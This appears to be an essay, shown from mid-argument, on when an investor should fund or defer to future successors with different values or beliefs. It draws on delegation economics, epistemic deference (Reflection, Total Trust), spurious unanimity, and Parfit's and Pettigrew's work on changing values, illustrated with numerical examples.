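With σ² = 4, the best p is 0.8 if b is 1 and 0.2 if b is 4.

| Power p | Loss if b = 1 | Loss if b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
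| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |

If the bias is one metre, the planner should want her successors to have most of the power they would like, and she loses little by giving them all of it. If it is four metres, a small amount of power still helps, since it lets them correct the worst errors in her guess, but she would rather they had no power than more than p = 0.4.

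The planner with heavily biased successors should therefore pay for their tide gauges but not for most of their bricks. She has to evaluate information and power separately, rather than make a single judgement about whether successors deserve investment, but each affects the value of the other. If successors have learned only a share k of the variance, the best level of power is kσ²/(kσ² + b²). For b = 1, this is 0.5 when they have learned a quarter of the variance and 0.8 when they have learned all of it. If they know nothing, it is zero, because they could only move the wall in the direction of their bias. Information is also worthless to the planner if successors have no power to use it.

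MichaelA and JustinShovelain rank the three traits in their title by how reliably increasing each one helps: benevolence first, then intelligence, then power. They reason that a well-meaning person with a mistaken plan may abandon it after learning more, whereas extra power only helps her pursue it further. They count helping someone find a well-paid job and boosting economic growth as increases in power. Growth is harder to defend on their view, because it empowers people below the threshold along with everyone else.

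### Lessons from the economics of delegation

Economists have studied the principal-agent problem inside firms and governments, where an owner or minister may rely on an agent who knows more than she does. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the theory to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis and his 1984 publication, *On The Theory of Delegation*. It describes a principal who wants the agent to search widely for the best option, but also wants to stop him from pursuing his own aims too aggressively.

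Holmström's principal can keep partial control by letting the agent pick any option within an interval. Suppose the right height for the sea wall is equally likely to be anywhere from three metres below the planner's best guess to three metres above it. If her loss is the square of the error in metres, building to her best guess now has an expected loss of 3. Her successors will know the right height exactly but will want to build two metres higher, so giving them full control would be worse, with a loss of 4.

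She could instead forbid any wall more than one metre above her best guess. One time in three, the successors' target lies below this ceiling, and they build two metres too high as before. Two times in three they build up to the ceiling, which is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with an average loss of 4/3. Her overall loss is

(1/3) × 4 + (2/3) × (4/3) = 20/9, or about 2.2.

So the ceiling makes it worth deferring to people she could not otherwise trust with the decision. If their bias were three metres or more, no ceiling would help, and she should build at her best guess.

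A ceiling is useful only if the agent responds to the facts. Hu and Lei (2022), in *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation*, study agents whose preferences don't depend on the facts. A successor who always wants the tallest possible wall will build up to any ceiling, so the planner gets whatever height she wrote into the rule and gains nothing from his expertise. He is the indifferent successor again, with c = 0 and a strong preference of his own. Hu and Lei instead consider an arrangement in which the principal can only accept the agent's proposal or reject it and take an outside option.

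Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compares delegating a decision with asking for advice. A principal could keep the decision and ask the agent what he knows, but an agent with different aims has reason to distort his answer. Dessein finds that the principal should delegate as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty, which has the same form as the condition b² < kσ². He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

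In one respect, deferral looks better to a planner than to a manager in a firm facing the same conflict. The manager can keep control and still ask her staff for advice, but the planner cannot ask people who have not been born. If the planner does not defer, she must decide without their information.

The comparison is less comforting in other respects, because the planner will not be there to enforce a ceiling or use a veto. She could leave either to a court or a board of trustees, but the next century's judges and trustees will also be successors with their own aims. Those aims do not necessarily rule this out, because Dessein identifies cases in which the principal does best to hand control to an intermediary.

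*Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* describes a minister who hears a junior official's report through a senior official. If the senior official's bias runs opposite to the junior's, his filtering can improve what reaches the minister. The paper finds that for some levels of disagreement, delegating is strictly worse than listening, which contradicts the strong form of Dessein's result. The case for delegation therefore depends on which other channels of communication exist.

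Payments can also settle conflicts between living people. In a model by Foerster and Habermacher (2025), the agent can charge the principal for her services or pay for the right to decide. The choice of who decides then maximises their combined payoff. Future generations cannot pay anyone alive today to trust them. Greaves and colleagues ask how an unusually patient government might give later, less patient governments an incentive to continue its investments, which would be a payment from the present to the future.

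Aghion and Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The person with the relevant information often has the real authority. This makes it harder to give successors information without power. If only one ministry can interpret the tide gauges, that ministry will largely decide the height of the wall. Aghion and Tirole also argue that an agent with more real authority shows more initiative, but the principal loses control. In the sea-wall model, successors learned a share k of the variance however little power they had. If learning takes effort, successors who can move the wall only a fifth of the way to their target may not bother to study the sea.

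### Rivalry and bargaining among successors

In both models, a single successor or a united group makes the decision. The future will probably contain many groups at once, only some of which share the investor's aims. If a, i and o are the shares of resources that these groups control, the formula G(a − o) gives the same answer. But groups that exist together can also fight or trade, which changes the result.

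Suppose the donor's allies have $3 million for an election campaign, their opponents have $2 million, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the spending. The allies have a 60% chance. If economic growth doubles both budgets, their chance is still 60%, and the campaigns have used up another $5 million. Under the funding model, this growth would have counted as a gain. In such a contest, an investment helps the allies only if it raises their side's share. Greaves and colleagues ask how wealth will be distributed among people with different moral values, and whether those who care about the long term will control a growing share because they are more patient. If so, a would rise over time without any persuasion.

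Even successors on good terms have to coordinate. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization* (2008) models a company whose division managers each know their own local conditions, have their own interests, and can talk to one another and to headquarters. A greater need for coordination makes the managers communicate better with each other but worse with headquarters. In this model, leaving decisions to the managers can therefore be better than having headquarters make them, even when coordination is extremely important. By analogy, if an investor spreads capacity among several groups, they may still be able to act together.

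Successors with rival goals can waste what an investor gives them. Suppose two groups each have 1 unit to spend, either on medical research that is worth 0.7 to each group or on promoting their own values, which benefits the promoter by 1 and harms the other group by 1. If both fund research, each gets 1.4. If both promote their values, the effects cancel out and each gets nothing. But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each group would gain 0.3 by switching from research to promotion, whatever the other does.

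In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik argued that spreading values is often more important than reducing the risk of extinction. He later added a note withdrawing his support for the parts of the essay that encourage people to defect in such dilemmas. He now thinks that purely promotional work wastes resources that could go to projects everyone benefits from, although he still welcomes arguments that help people discover what they really care about. *Against moral advocacy*, a blog post by Paul Christiano (2013), helped to change his mind. It doubts that altruists should try to change long-term social values, and says that doing so would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

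If groups can make binding agreements, a minority may get much more than its share of resources would suggest. Imagine a society with 100 laboratories and 100 theatres. The donor's allies own 30 of each and care only about laboratories, while everyone else cares only about theatres. Without trade, the allies have 30 useful buildings. If they trade their 30 theatres for 30 more laboratories, they have 60, twice what the funding model would have predicted for the donor, and the majority owns every theatre.

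Indifferent successors are good partners for such a trade because they give up nothing they want. Opposed successors have much less to offer because whatever pleases one side displeases the other, though both may save money by agreeing not to fight. Opposed successors may also make threats. A group that knows how much the donor's allies dread biological weapons can demand payment for not building them, so the allies can end up worse off than if nobody could negotiate.

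All of this requires someone who shares the donor's values to take part in the bargaining. If her allies hold 30% of the world's resources, they can trade. A 30% chance that they will control everything gives the same value of a, but in the other 70% of cases nobody can make a deal on her behalf. An investor who expects successors to bargain therefore has a reason to spread capacity among several groups rather than bet on which one will prevail.

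### When a near miss is worth almost nothing

In the sea-wall model, people who are nearly right lose little, because squaring a small error makes it smaller. But some things have value only if someone gets them exactly right. Suppose the wall works only if its height is within a quarter of a metre of θ. If it is lower than that, the storm still floods the town, and if it is higher, the foundations give way.

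Suppose again that θ is equally likely to lie anywhere from three metres below the planner's best guess to three metres above it, and that her successors will know θ exactly but build half a metre too high. If loss is measured by squared distance from θ, her expected loss is 0.25 if she defers and 3 if she builds now, so she should defer. If all that matters is whether the wall works, her successors will always fail, while her own guess has a one-in-twelve chance of success, so she should build now even though she knows less than they will.

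On some moral views, a future that lacks just one thing may be worthless. Bostrom's rich civilisation of machines without consciousness has almost everything that people hope for from the future, but it is worth nothing to someone who thinks that only conscious lives have value. An investor with such a view can take little comfort in knowing that her successors will agree with her about most things.

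People today agree about a good deal, but *Convergence and Compromise* predicts only very limited kinds of convergence in values. It finds unconvincing the argument that humanity already broadly shares the same values because people with very different worldviews all want health, wealth and autonomy, and because many apparently moral disputes are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. One reason for caution is that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree about them for centuries and still do entirely different things once they have enough of both.

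The form of a compromise matters greatly to someone with all-or-nothing values. If one party wants a sea wall two metres high and another wants four, they may settle on three. That is a reasonable bargain under squared loss, but it helps neither party if a near miss is worthless. They would do better to divide the coast and each build the wall they want on their half. An investor with such values should therefore hope for successors who split resources between them instead of blending their aims. If successors will blend their aims, the funding model should treat even those who agree with her about nearly everything as indifferent.

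## What if successors form their beliefs differently?

Even if the fellowship's graduates want exactly what the donor wants, they may spend her money in ways she would think mistaken, because they may disagree with her about what each project will achieve. How much this should worry her depends on why they disagree.

The graduates may have more evidence than the donor had, or they may read the same evidence differently, for example because they distrust trials. They may also start from different prior probabilities, which are the degrees of belief a person has before seeing the evidence. The donor might think that half of all new vaccines work, while graduates who grew up during a run of successes might think that nine in ten do.

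Good's theorem on free information guarantees a gain only when successors have more evidence and are otherwise like the investor. His proof uses the same probabilities to predict what the informed person will choose and to evaluate that choice. If the successors have different priors or interpret the evidence differently, they may choose something that the investor would expect to turn out worse than her own choice today.

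### One test, several readers

Suppose a donor thinks a project is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm. Going ahead without more evidence then has an expected value of 0, the same as doing nothing. After she hands over the decision, a test that is right 80% of the time will become available. She would put the project's expected value at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 after a favourable result and −6 after an unfavourable one, and she considers the two results equally likely.

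| Successor | When she goes ahead | Expected value to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the test correctly | After a favourable result | 0.5 × 6 = 3 |
| Ignores the test | Always | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 |
| Reads the test backwards | After an unfavourable result | 0.5 × (−6) = −3 |

Someone who believes that companies rig the trials of their worst products might read a test backwards. She means well, but the donor would be better off without the test, and making it more accurate increases the damage. With a test that is right 95% of the time, a reader who interprets it correctly is worth 4.5 to the donor, and one who reads it backwards is worth −4.5. A donor who expects backwards readers should therefore pay for training in statistics before trials.

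All these figures depend on the donor's view of the test. If she is the one who has it backwards, the graduate she values at −3 will do well.

Different priors are less dangerous in this example. A graduate who starts out 90% sure that the project is good will still be about 69% sure after an unfavourable result, so she goes ahead whatever the test shows and is worth 0, just like someone who ignores it. But if a second, independent test is also unfavourable, her confidence falls to 36% and she stops. With two tests she is worth 3, as much as the donor could have gained from the same tests herself. More evidence can make up for a difference in priors, unless someone starts out completely certain. It doesn't help with a successor who ignores evidence, and it makes one who reads evidence backwards more confident in her mistakes.

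How much a graduate's overconfidence matters also depends on the stakes. Suppose the project would do 50 units of harm if it failed, instead of 10. The donor would then reject it even after a favourable result, when it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. A graduate who thinks the test is right 95% of the time would go ahead, because by her figures the project is worth 7. She would then be worth −1 to the donor, down from 3 in the original example, where her overconfidence did not change her choice. So if a donor does not know which decisions her successors will face, it is not enough to know how they would handle one of them.

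### When should people trust their own later opinions?

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a strict answer in 1984, which he called Reflection. Let Cr₀(A) be someone's present credence, or degree of belief, in a claim A, and Cr₁(A) her credence at some later time. The principle is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

In words, on the supposition that she will later be 80% confident of A, she should be 80% confident of it now. Her present credence should therefore equal the average of the credences she might later have, weighted by their probabilities. The donor in the example satisfies this condition if she expects to see the test herself, because she is now at 50% and is equally likely to end up at 80% or 20%.

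Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that anyone who violates it will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. Suppose the donor thinks the project has only a 50% chance of being good even if she later becomes 80% sure of it. She will now agree to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the project is good, with the sale taking effect only if she reaches 80%. If she does, she will buy the ticket back for 80 cents and lose 30 cents. If she has a 50% chance of reaching 80%, a side bet on whether she gets there can spread the loss, so that she loses 15 cents either way.

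*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) sorts the many apparent exceptions to Reflection into six types. In one exception, from the philosopher David Christensen, a person knows she is about to take a drug that will make her 99% sure she can fly by flapping her arms. She should not start believing now that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. She should not lower her present confidence that she is eating spaghetti to 10%.

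Misleading evidence can cause the same trouble. A magician may be so persuasive that he will convince you he knows how a coin landed, whether or not he does. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to his critics that most of their examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew beforehand that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

Briggs's own example is the closest to the fellowship. An agnostic is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where every professor believes that people can choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would make her 90% confident that God exists. This gives her no reason to become more religious today, because the change would come from new standards of belief rather than from anything she had learned about God. Similarly, a donor who chooses where her graduates study may be choosing their conclusions. If she sends them to a school that teaches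 distrust of trials, she cannot count their later distrust as evidence against trials.

Briggs keeps a qualified version of the principle, on which people should follow Reflection if they are certain that they will receive only true evidence and will conditionalize on it. To conditionalize is to adopt the credences they already had on the supposition that the evidence was true. People who are nearly certain of this should come close to following Reflection. Those with serious doubts should allow for them, and Briggs argues that the Dutch book then reveals self-doubt, not incoherence. The donor may have good reason to doubt what she will believe in thirty years. She has at least as much reason to doubt people she has never met, who may lack her standards and also records of things she knows. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (2023) adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting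 and other unfavourable changes of opinion.

### Trusting another person's judgement

Reflection may be too strict even for a good expert. The donor can sensibly leave a decision to someone without being willing to adopt that person's exact degree of confidence. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) therefore says that you defer to an expert when, whatever decision you face, you would rather have it made with her probabilities than with your own. The paper compares this to giving her power of attorney.

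To adapt an example from Dorst and colleagues, suppose a donor thinks a disease is equally likely to spread by water or by air. If it spreads by water, her expert will be 90% sure that it does, and if it spreads by air, the expert will be 80% sure of that. The expert is always closer to the truth than the donor, so the donor should let the expert decide. But if the donor learned that the expert was 90% sure of water, she could be completely sure of it, because the expert is 90% sure of water only when that is the answer. Under Reflection, she would stop at 90%. The expert cannot make the same inference because she is unsure whether her own opinion is the one the evidence supports. Dorst and colleagues call such experts "modest" and prove that nobody can satisfy Reflection while allowing that an expert might be modest.

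They also prove that their definition is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. In the donor's case, for any quantity X and any number t, it requires

E_donor(X | E_successor(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

Suppose that if a donor learned only that her successor's estimate of a quantity X was at least t, her own estimate would also be at least t. If this holds for every X and t, then letting the successor's opinions guide a choice never lowers its expected value by the donor's own estimate. Otherwise, there is some decision the donor would rather make herself.

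In the original example, let X be the value of the project. The correct reader estimates it at 6 after a favourable result, and the donor would too. The backwards reader estimates it at 6 after an unfavourable result, when the donor would estimate −6, so she fails the condition. The graduate who thinks the test is right 95% of the time also fails, because she estimates 9 when the donor would estimate 6.

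By contrast, a graduate who thinks the test is right only 60% of the time estimates the project at 2 after a favourable result, well below the donor's estimate of 6. She may miss some opportunities, but the donor does at least as well by leaving the decision to her as by choosing now, provided the decision depends only on whether the project is good. A donor who cannot see the evidence herself is safer with successors who underweight it than with those who overweight it.

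Total Trust also rules out some kinds of predictable disagreement, because the donor's present opinion must be an average of the opinions her successor might have. If she is 50% confident that a programme works, and is sure the graduates will be at least 60% confident whatever they learn, she does not fully trust them on the subject. She may still be right to fund them, but she needs a reason other than trust in their judgement.

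Few people deserve trust on every question. Dorst and colleagues point out that we might trust political opponents about what their favourite news network says, but not about whether it is correct. They conjecture that trust and deference also coincide when limited to a single question, but leave part of the proof open. Limited trust is more realistic for the donor than complete deference. She might let the graduates choose among vaccines but have someone else invest the endowment. The graduates' values must still match hers, since an expert with power of attorney is supposed to apply her own probabilities to her client's aims.

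### Agreement for opposite reasons

Suppose one of the graduates reads the test backwards and also wants the project to do harm. A favourable result convinces her that the project is harmful, so she goes ahead, as the donor would. Her value is 3, but it falls to −3 if somebody teaches her to read the test correctly.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement spurious. He criticises the principle that if everyone in a society prefers one option to another, the society should prefer it too. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods and people that it will end a way of life they consider backward. The others love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to make that life a little more convenient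 without threatening it. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to build the bridge, though he does not treat it as a reason to refuse either.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) uses a numerical example of a duel to make the same point. Each of two gentlemen values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5, so he will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts his own chance at 85% or more, so both want the duel, though they could not both want it if they agreed about who was likely to win. In response, the paper applies the unanimity principle only to options whose outcomes everyone assigns the same probabilities. It shows that society's probabilities must then be a weighted combination of its members' probabilities, and its values a weighted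 combination of their values. If the two men count equally, either result of the duel is worth −2, which is worse than no duel.

Investing in a capacity that all sides endorse can be a duel of this kind. Suppose two parties both want a powerful education ministry, which will teach the values of whichever party controls it in thirty years. Each party values its own control at 1 and its rival's at −1.5, and each is 70% sure that it will win. Both therefore expect a gain of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.25. But their chances of winning cannot add up to more than 100%. If they agreed on the probabilities, their expected gains would add up to −0.5, whatever those probabilities were, so at least one party is supporting an investment that it would oppose if it were better informed about its chances.

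Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, suggest a test for such cases. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must also be some belief they could all share that would justify each person's preference. They accept trade based on different tastes, because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs may mean that somebody is mistaken. The education ministry fails this test. A network for detecting new diseases could easily pass, since people with very different aims would all want it if they agreed that a pandemic was likely.

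Philosophical research is harder to classify. A donor and her opponents may both fund it because each side expects careful reflection to vindicate its own morality. She can still support it for her own reasons, but her opponents' support should not reassure her much, and they may withdraw it once the results start to come in.

Even people who agree on the probabilities can all be wrong if they have not shared what they know. In another example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains mostly black balls and a few white ones, and put it back. Each sees only her own ball. An observer asks each whether the total number of white balls drawn is probably even. If both drew white, each thinks hers is probably the only white one, so each answers no. The observer can work out from their answers that both balls were white, so the true answer is yes. The two would have worked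 this out too if they had heard each other's answers. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the related objection that the 2004 proposal can commit society to a preference that everyone would give up after pooling their private information. An investor who finds that everybody favours some capacity should therefore ask them why, and preferably let them hear one another's answers.

### Is a moral disagreement about beliefs or values?

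Mongin concedes that whether an agreement is spurious depends on how one divides people's reasons into beliefs and desires. In economic models, this division is an assumption, with beliefs represented as probabilities and desires as utilities, but moral views can be classed as either.

Suppose a graduate will pay a tenth as much to spare a chicken an hour of pain as to spare a human the same pain. She may think there is a 10% chance that a chicken's pain matters as much as a human's, and a 90% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Or she may be certain about every question of fact and care a tenth as much about a chicken's pain. She spends the same either way, so the donor cannot tell from her spending which is true.

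If people can discover moral truths, the donor can treat the graduate's view as a belief and ask whether to trust it. A later change of mind might then result from better evidence. If moral views are only preferences, there is nothing to be right about, and the same change of mind is value drift.

The donor also has no good way to check a moral belief. A statistician can work out how often a medical test is right by following the patients, but nobody can do the same for a moral argument, so it is hard to say whether someone has understood the argument correctly, ignored it or drawn the opposite conclusion from the one it supports. Suppose the donor predicts that three years of moral philosophy will turn most of her graduates into vegetarians. If the arguments persuade them, they may have learned something she doesn't know. If they change because all their friends are vegetarians, they are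 more like the student at William James University. Asking the graduates won't settle which it was, because they will probably credit the arguments in either case.

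## Whose values should decide whether the investment was good?

If the fellowship's graduates become vegetarians and spend the endowment on farm animals, the donor may think they have wasted it, while they think they have used it better than she would have. Every calculation so far has valued outcomes by her present values. She could instead judge by the values she would hold after ideal reflection, by the graduates' own values, or by a weighted combination of hers and theirs.

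A story about one man in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how much depends on this choice. A young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

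The middle-aged man is the young man's successor. Suppose the young man is also an investor, with 1,000 roubles that he can either give to the peasants now or use to drain a marsh that the document does not cover. The drained land will bring him 3,000 roubles in middle age, which he is sure he will then spend on his children. By the young man's values, every thousand roubles that goes to the peasants is worth 1 unit and money for his children is worth nothing. The older man's values are the reverse.

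| Standard | Giving the money now | Draining the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| The young man's present values | 1 | 0 |
| His values after ideal reflection | 1 − q | 3q |
| The older man's values | 0 | 3 |
| A weighted combination | 1 − w | 3w |

q is the probability that ideal reflection would lead the young man to agree with the older one, and w is the share of the total weight given to the older man's values. Draining the marsh is better if q or w, whichever the young man is using, is above a quarter. If the marsh returned nine times his money instead of three, the threshold would be a tenth.

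### Present values and value drift

An investor who judges by her present values follows orthodox decision theory, under which people should choose by what they believe and value (Pettigrew 2018, *Choosing for Changing Selves*). Whether the investment is good then depends, as in the funding model, on how likely her successors are to share her aims. If the young Russian had an even chance of remaining a socialist, the marsh would be worth 1.5 by his own values and he should drain it.

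In the blog post *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson argues that people today have a mess of opaque habits and desires instead of clear, abstract values, although evolution has been selecting those habits and desires for something much simpler to describe. He predicts that with enough further evolution, our descendants will probably know directly that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows.

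Hanson later added to *On Evolved Values* that many equilibria may be possible, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also serve other values. But he thought the conditions for such an equilibrium might be hard to maintain, and that the equilibrium could drift. One reader replied that "more descendants" was too simple, because genetic evolution also favours relatives who are not descendants.

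If Hanson is right, a donor who judges by her present values has little reason to enrich the distant future, because the people living then will use the extra wealth to create more people. A utilitarian who expected those additional people to be happy might not object.

Values could change just as much without any such selection. According to *The future of values*, if things go on as they have for thousands of years, our distant descendants' values will seem as strange to us as ours would to our distant ancestors. Better institutions could also change the balance between selfishness and altruism within people whose values stay the same. *Predicting what future people value* warns against the end-of-history illusion, in which people see how much they have changed but expect to change little from now on.

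In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes Hanson as treating fears of artificial intelligence as part of a broader fear of value change and of the future. If a donor objects to powerful machines only because they may not share her values, a similar objection applies to her remote descendants.

Judging an investment by present values is difficult because people often don't know what their values are. The summary of a talk by Hanson in Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* describes values as diverse even within one individual, and often hard to determine. People can also want their values to change. Pettigrew imagines a man called Giang who values only seriousness but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, and who knows that spending time with his friend Gail would bring about that change. If Giang counts only how much he values seriousness and frivolity now, time with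 Gail is a waste, but if he also counts his wish to value frivolity more, it may be a good investment.

A more serious difficulty is that the verdict depends on when someone gives it. The young Russian can say that draining the marsh would be a mistake, and thirty years later he can say with equal right that the mistake was giving the money away. The younger and older man each have an answer about what to do, but they share no answer about whether the investment was good.

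### When is a change of values a correction?

The young man may be unsure which moral view is correct, a state called moral uncertainty. If so, a successor who disagrees with him might be correcting a mistake. The relevant standard is then what he would value after ideal reflection, with full information, unlimited time and no errors of reasoning.

Suppose the young man thinks there is a 20% chance that such reflection would convince him to put his family first. By this standard, giving the money away now is worth 0.8. The value of draining the marsh depends on what would make him change his mind later.

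| What guides the older man | When he spends the money on his children | Value of the marsh |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | Only if ideal reflection would favour it | 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 3 = 3 |
| His old ideals | Never | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 |
| A comfortable life | Always | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 |

A later self who changes his mind only for good reasons is worth more to the young man than one who never changes it. But if comfort is what changes his mind, the young man would do better to give the money away now, even though his later self might be right by luck. So the young man's doubts about socialism do not automatically give him a reason to trust his later self. He also needs to think that his later views will depend on which view is correct.

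Two of Pettigrew's examples illustrate the difference. Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity only slightly more than self-direction now, but if she joins the police she will probably come to value it more, because people tend to take on values that suit their jobs and their friends. This would happen whether or not conformity deserves more respect than she gives it. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel, knowing that writing it would raise her literary standards so far that her own book would no longer meet them. Her change looks much more like learning, even though it would lower her opinion of what she had achieved.

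Calling a change in values progress requires a standard other than which values came later. If later values were better just because they were later, any change would count as an improvement. A socialist who became a conservative would have made progress, and so would a conservative who became a socialist.

In an exchange in *Predicting what future people value*, a commenter compared forecasting future values to doing moral philosophy, on the hopeful assumption that future people would be wiser and better informed. The author replied that values won't necessarily evolve towards wisdom, since evolution doesn't optimise for it. Nick Bostrom and Hanson, for example, had explored how competition, such as a race to colonise space, might select against compassion. The author added that people have reason to worry about this whether or not they believe in moral truths.

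If ideal reflection is the standard, the value of an investment is hard to establish, because nobody has completed an ideal reflection. Pettigrew considers a related proposal, which he calls the One True Utility Solution, and finds the objectivism behind it implausibly strong. If there is no single correct set of values, people might reflect ideally and still disagree, and the donor would have to choose whose reflection to use.

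### Judging by what successors want

By the older Russian's values, draining the marsh is worth 3 and giving the money away is worth nothing. Other investments in capacity also usually do well by the successors' values, almost by definition. The exceptions are investments that successors cannot use, or that they use to block one another's goals.

Philosophers and economists have faced the same issue in debates about what we owe future generations. The philosopher Martin Golding doubted that we can know what to want for people whose conception of the good life differs from ours. For example, a planner who admires country life might preserve villages for people who will prefer to live in towers.

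The economist Robert Solow argued, in effect, that we owe future people a general capacity to live well. If he is right, a planner only has to predict what will be useful to people with many different wants, not what her successors will want. This argument closely fits the case for investing in capacity, but no capacity is completely general. Drained land is useful to heirs who want to grow wheat for peasants or pay for a son's education, but much less useful to an heir who loves wading birds, which need wetland.

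Brian Barry, a political philosopher, worried about futures in which people hold ideals we reject. Suppose a society brings its children up to enjoy serving a hereditary ruler. As adults, they may have everything they want and be grateful for the schools that taught them to want it. If we judge by their values, the schools were an excellent investment, but few people today would be willing to pay for them.

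Judging the investment by the successors' satisfaction is difficult because that satisfaction can come from either an improved world or lowered demands. Pettigrew discusses a person who can either reduce the oppression in the world or change her own values so that she accepts it. If only the satisfaction of her later values matters, she should do whichever is easier. By the same standard, an investor could do very well by making her successors easy to please.

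Asking successors afterwards whether they approve does not help either. In an article on nudges, which steer people towards a choice without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a test that counts a nudge as legitimate if the person later judges it legitimate. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein had objected that a nudge can lead to an experience that changes the person's values, so she approves only because of the change.

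In a harder case from Pettigrew's book, Deborah has a virus, and if she becomes pregnant now, her child will very likely develop an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, her child won't face that risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love her child and be glad she had that child instead of another. Her future gladness is still a bad reason not to wait, because she would be just as glad of a child she had later, and she now strongly prefers to wait. Similarly, people who grow up after an investment may prefer the world it produced, but people who grew up without it might have been just as attached to theirs.

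### Autonomy and paternalism

Another reason to accept successors' verdicts is that the decision may be theirs to make. Parfit's discussion of the Russian's wife begins from the common view that someone of sound mind can always release another person from a promise made to him. He compares this to a general who tells his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order to the contrary. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. On this view, the wife is free to revoke the document once her husband releases her from her promise.

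Parfit thinks she can still believe that she isn't released from her promise. She may regard the young man she married as a different self from the man now asking, and so as the only one who could release her. *Reasons and Persons* argues that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connection, which includes continuity of character and comes in degrees, so a great enough change can be somewhat like a death. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) replies that the example is more complex than Parfit allows, and that the world he describes might be far more difficult to live in.

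Treating the two men as different selves also creates a problem for the young man. If the older man is like somebody else, the young man is giving away an estate that somebody else will inherit. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and cannot defend themselves against what people do now. He thinks a boy acts wrongly if he starts smoking and hardly cares that he may suffer for it fifty years later. He also thinks others should stop people from doing to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to other people.

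This strengthens the case for paternalism, which means forcing people to act in their own interests. But Parfit defends the later self against the earlier one, so his argument gives an investor no right to control her successors for their own good. He also accepts two familiar objections to paternalism, that it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes and that it is harder for others to know that these are mistakes. Both objections are stronger when the would-be paternalist lives a century earlier and knows less than the people she wants to guide.

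The young Russian, however, binds his later self for the peasants' sake, not the older man's, so he isn't a paternalist. A donor who forbids her graduates to spend the endowment on experiments that endanger the public can defend the rule in the same way, without claiming to know the graduates' interests better than they do. Autonomy is a strong reason to let people run their own lives, but a much weaker one to let them decide what happens to everyone else, including the peasants, whom nobody in Parfit's story consults.

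Respect for autonomy is also a reason not to interfere with what successors already have, which is different from a reason to give them more. The young man can accept that the older man may spend his own money as he likes and still decline to drain the marsh for him. If he does drain it, he may attach conditions. But Parfit notes that while someone can clearly promise to help you and all your later selves, it is less clear that he can commit his own later selves to help you. Likewise, a generation may promise to help its successors without being able to bind them to continue the work.

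Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have hardly considered the questions that changing values raise about autonomy. The Global Priorities Institute asks in its 2024 agenda whether a long-term perspective favours open, exploratory institutions over utopian blueprints, because such institutions could make the most of later improvements in values and information. An investor persuaded by this reasoning would leave her successors free to revise what she had built, but she would be counting on values and information to improve.

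### Combining the investor's values with the successors'

*Choosing for Changing Selves* is about people who expect their values to change, as Pettigrew did when he was deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes that such a person think of herself as a corporation whose members are her past, present and future selves, with her present self as the current chief executive, who decides on behalf of them all.

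A person's selves contribute their values but not their beliefs. For each way the world might go, she takes a weighted average of how much each of her selves would value it. She then calculates expected value with her present probabilities. In one version of Aneri's choice, she currently values a life in the police at 3 and a life in conservation at 5. If she became a police officer, she would come to value that life at 10, while in conservation her values would stay the same. If we ignore her past selves, she should join the police when her future self's weight is above two-sevenths. At exactly two-sevenths, the police life has an average value of 3 × 5/7 + 10 × 2/7 = 5, the same as conservation.

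The Russian's sum has the same form. If he gives the older man's values a weight of w, draining the marsh is worth 3w and giving the money away is worth 1 − w. The arithmetic is the same, with q in place of w, for a young man who is sure he will change and thinks there is a probability q that his older self will be right. A convincing argument for socialism should lower q, but it gives the young man no reason to lower w, which measures how much the older man's wishes count even if he is wrong.

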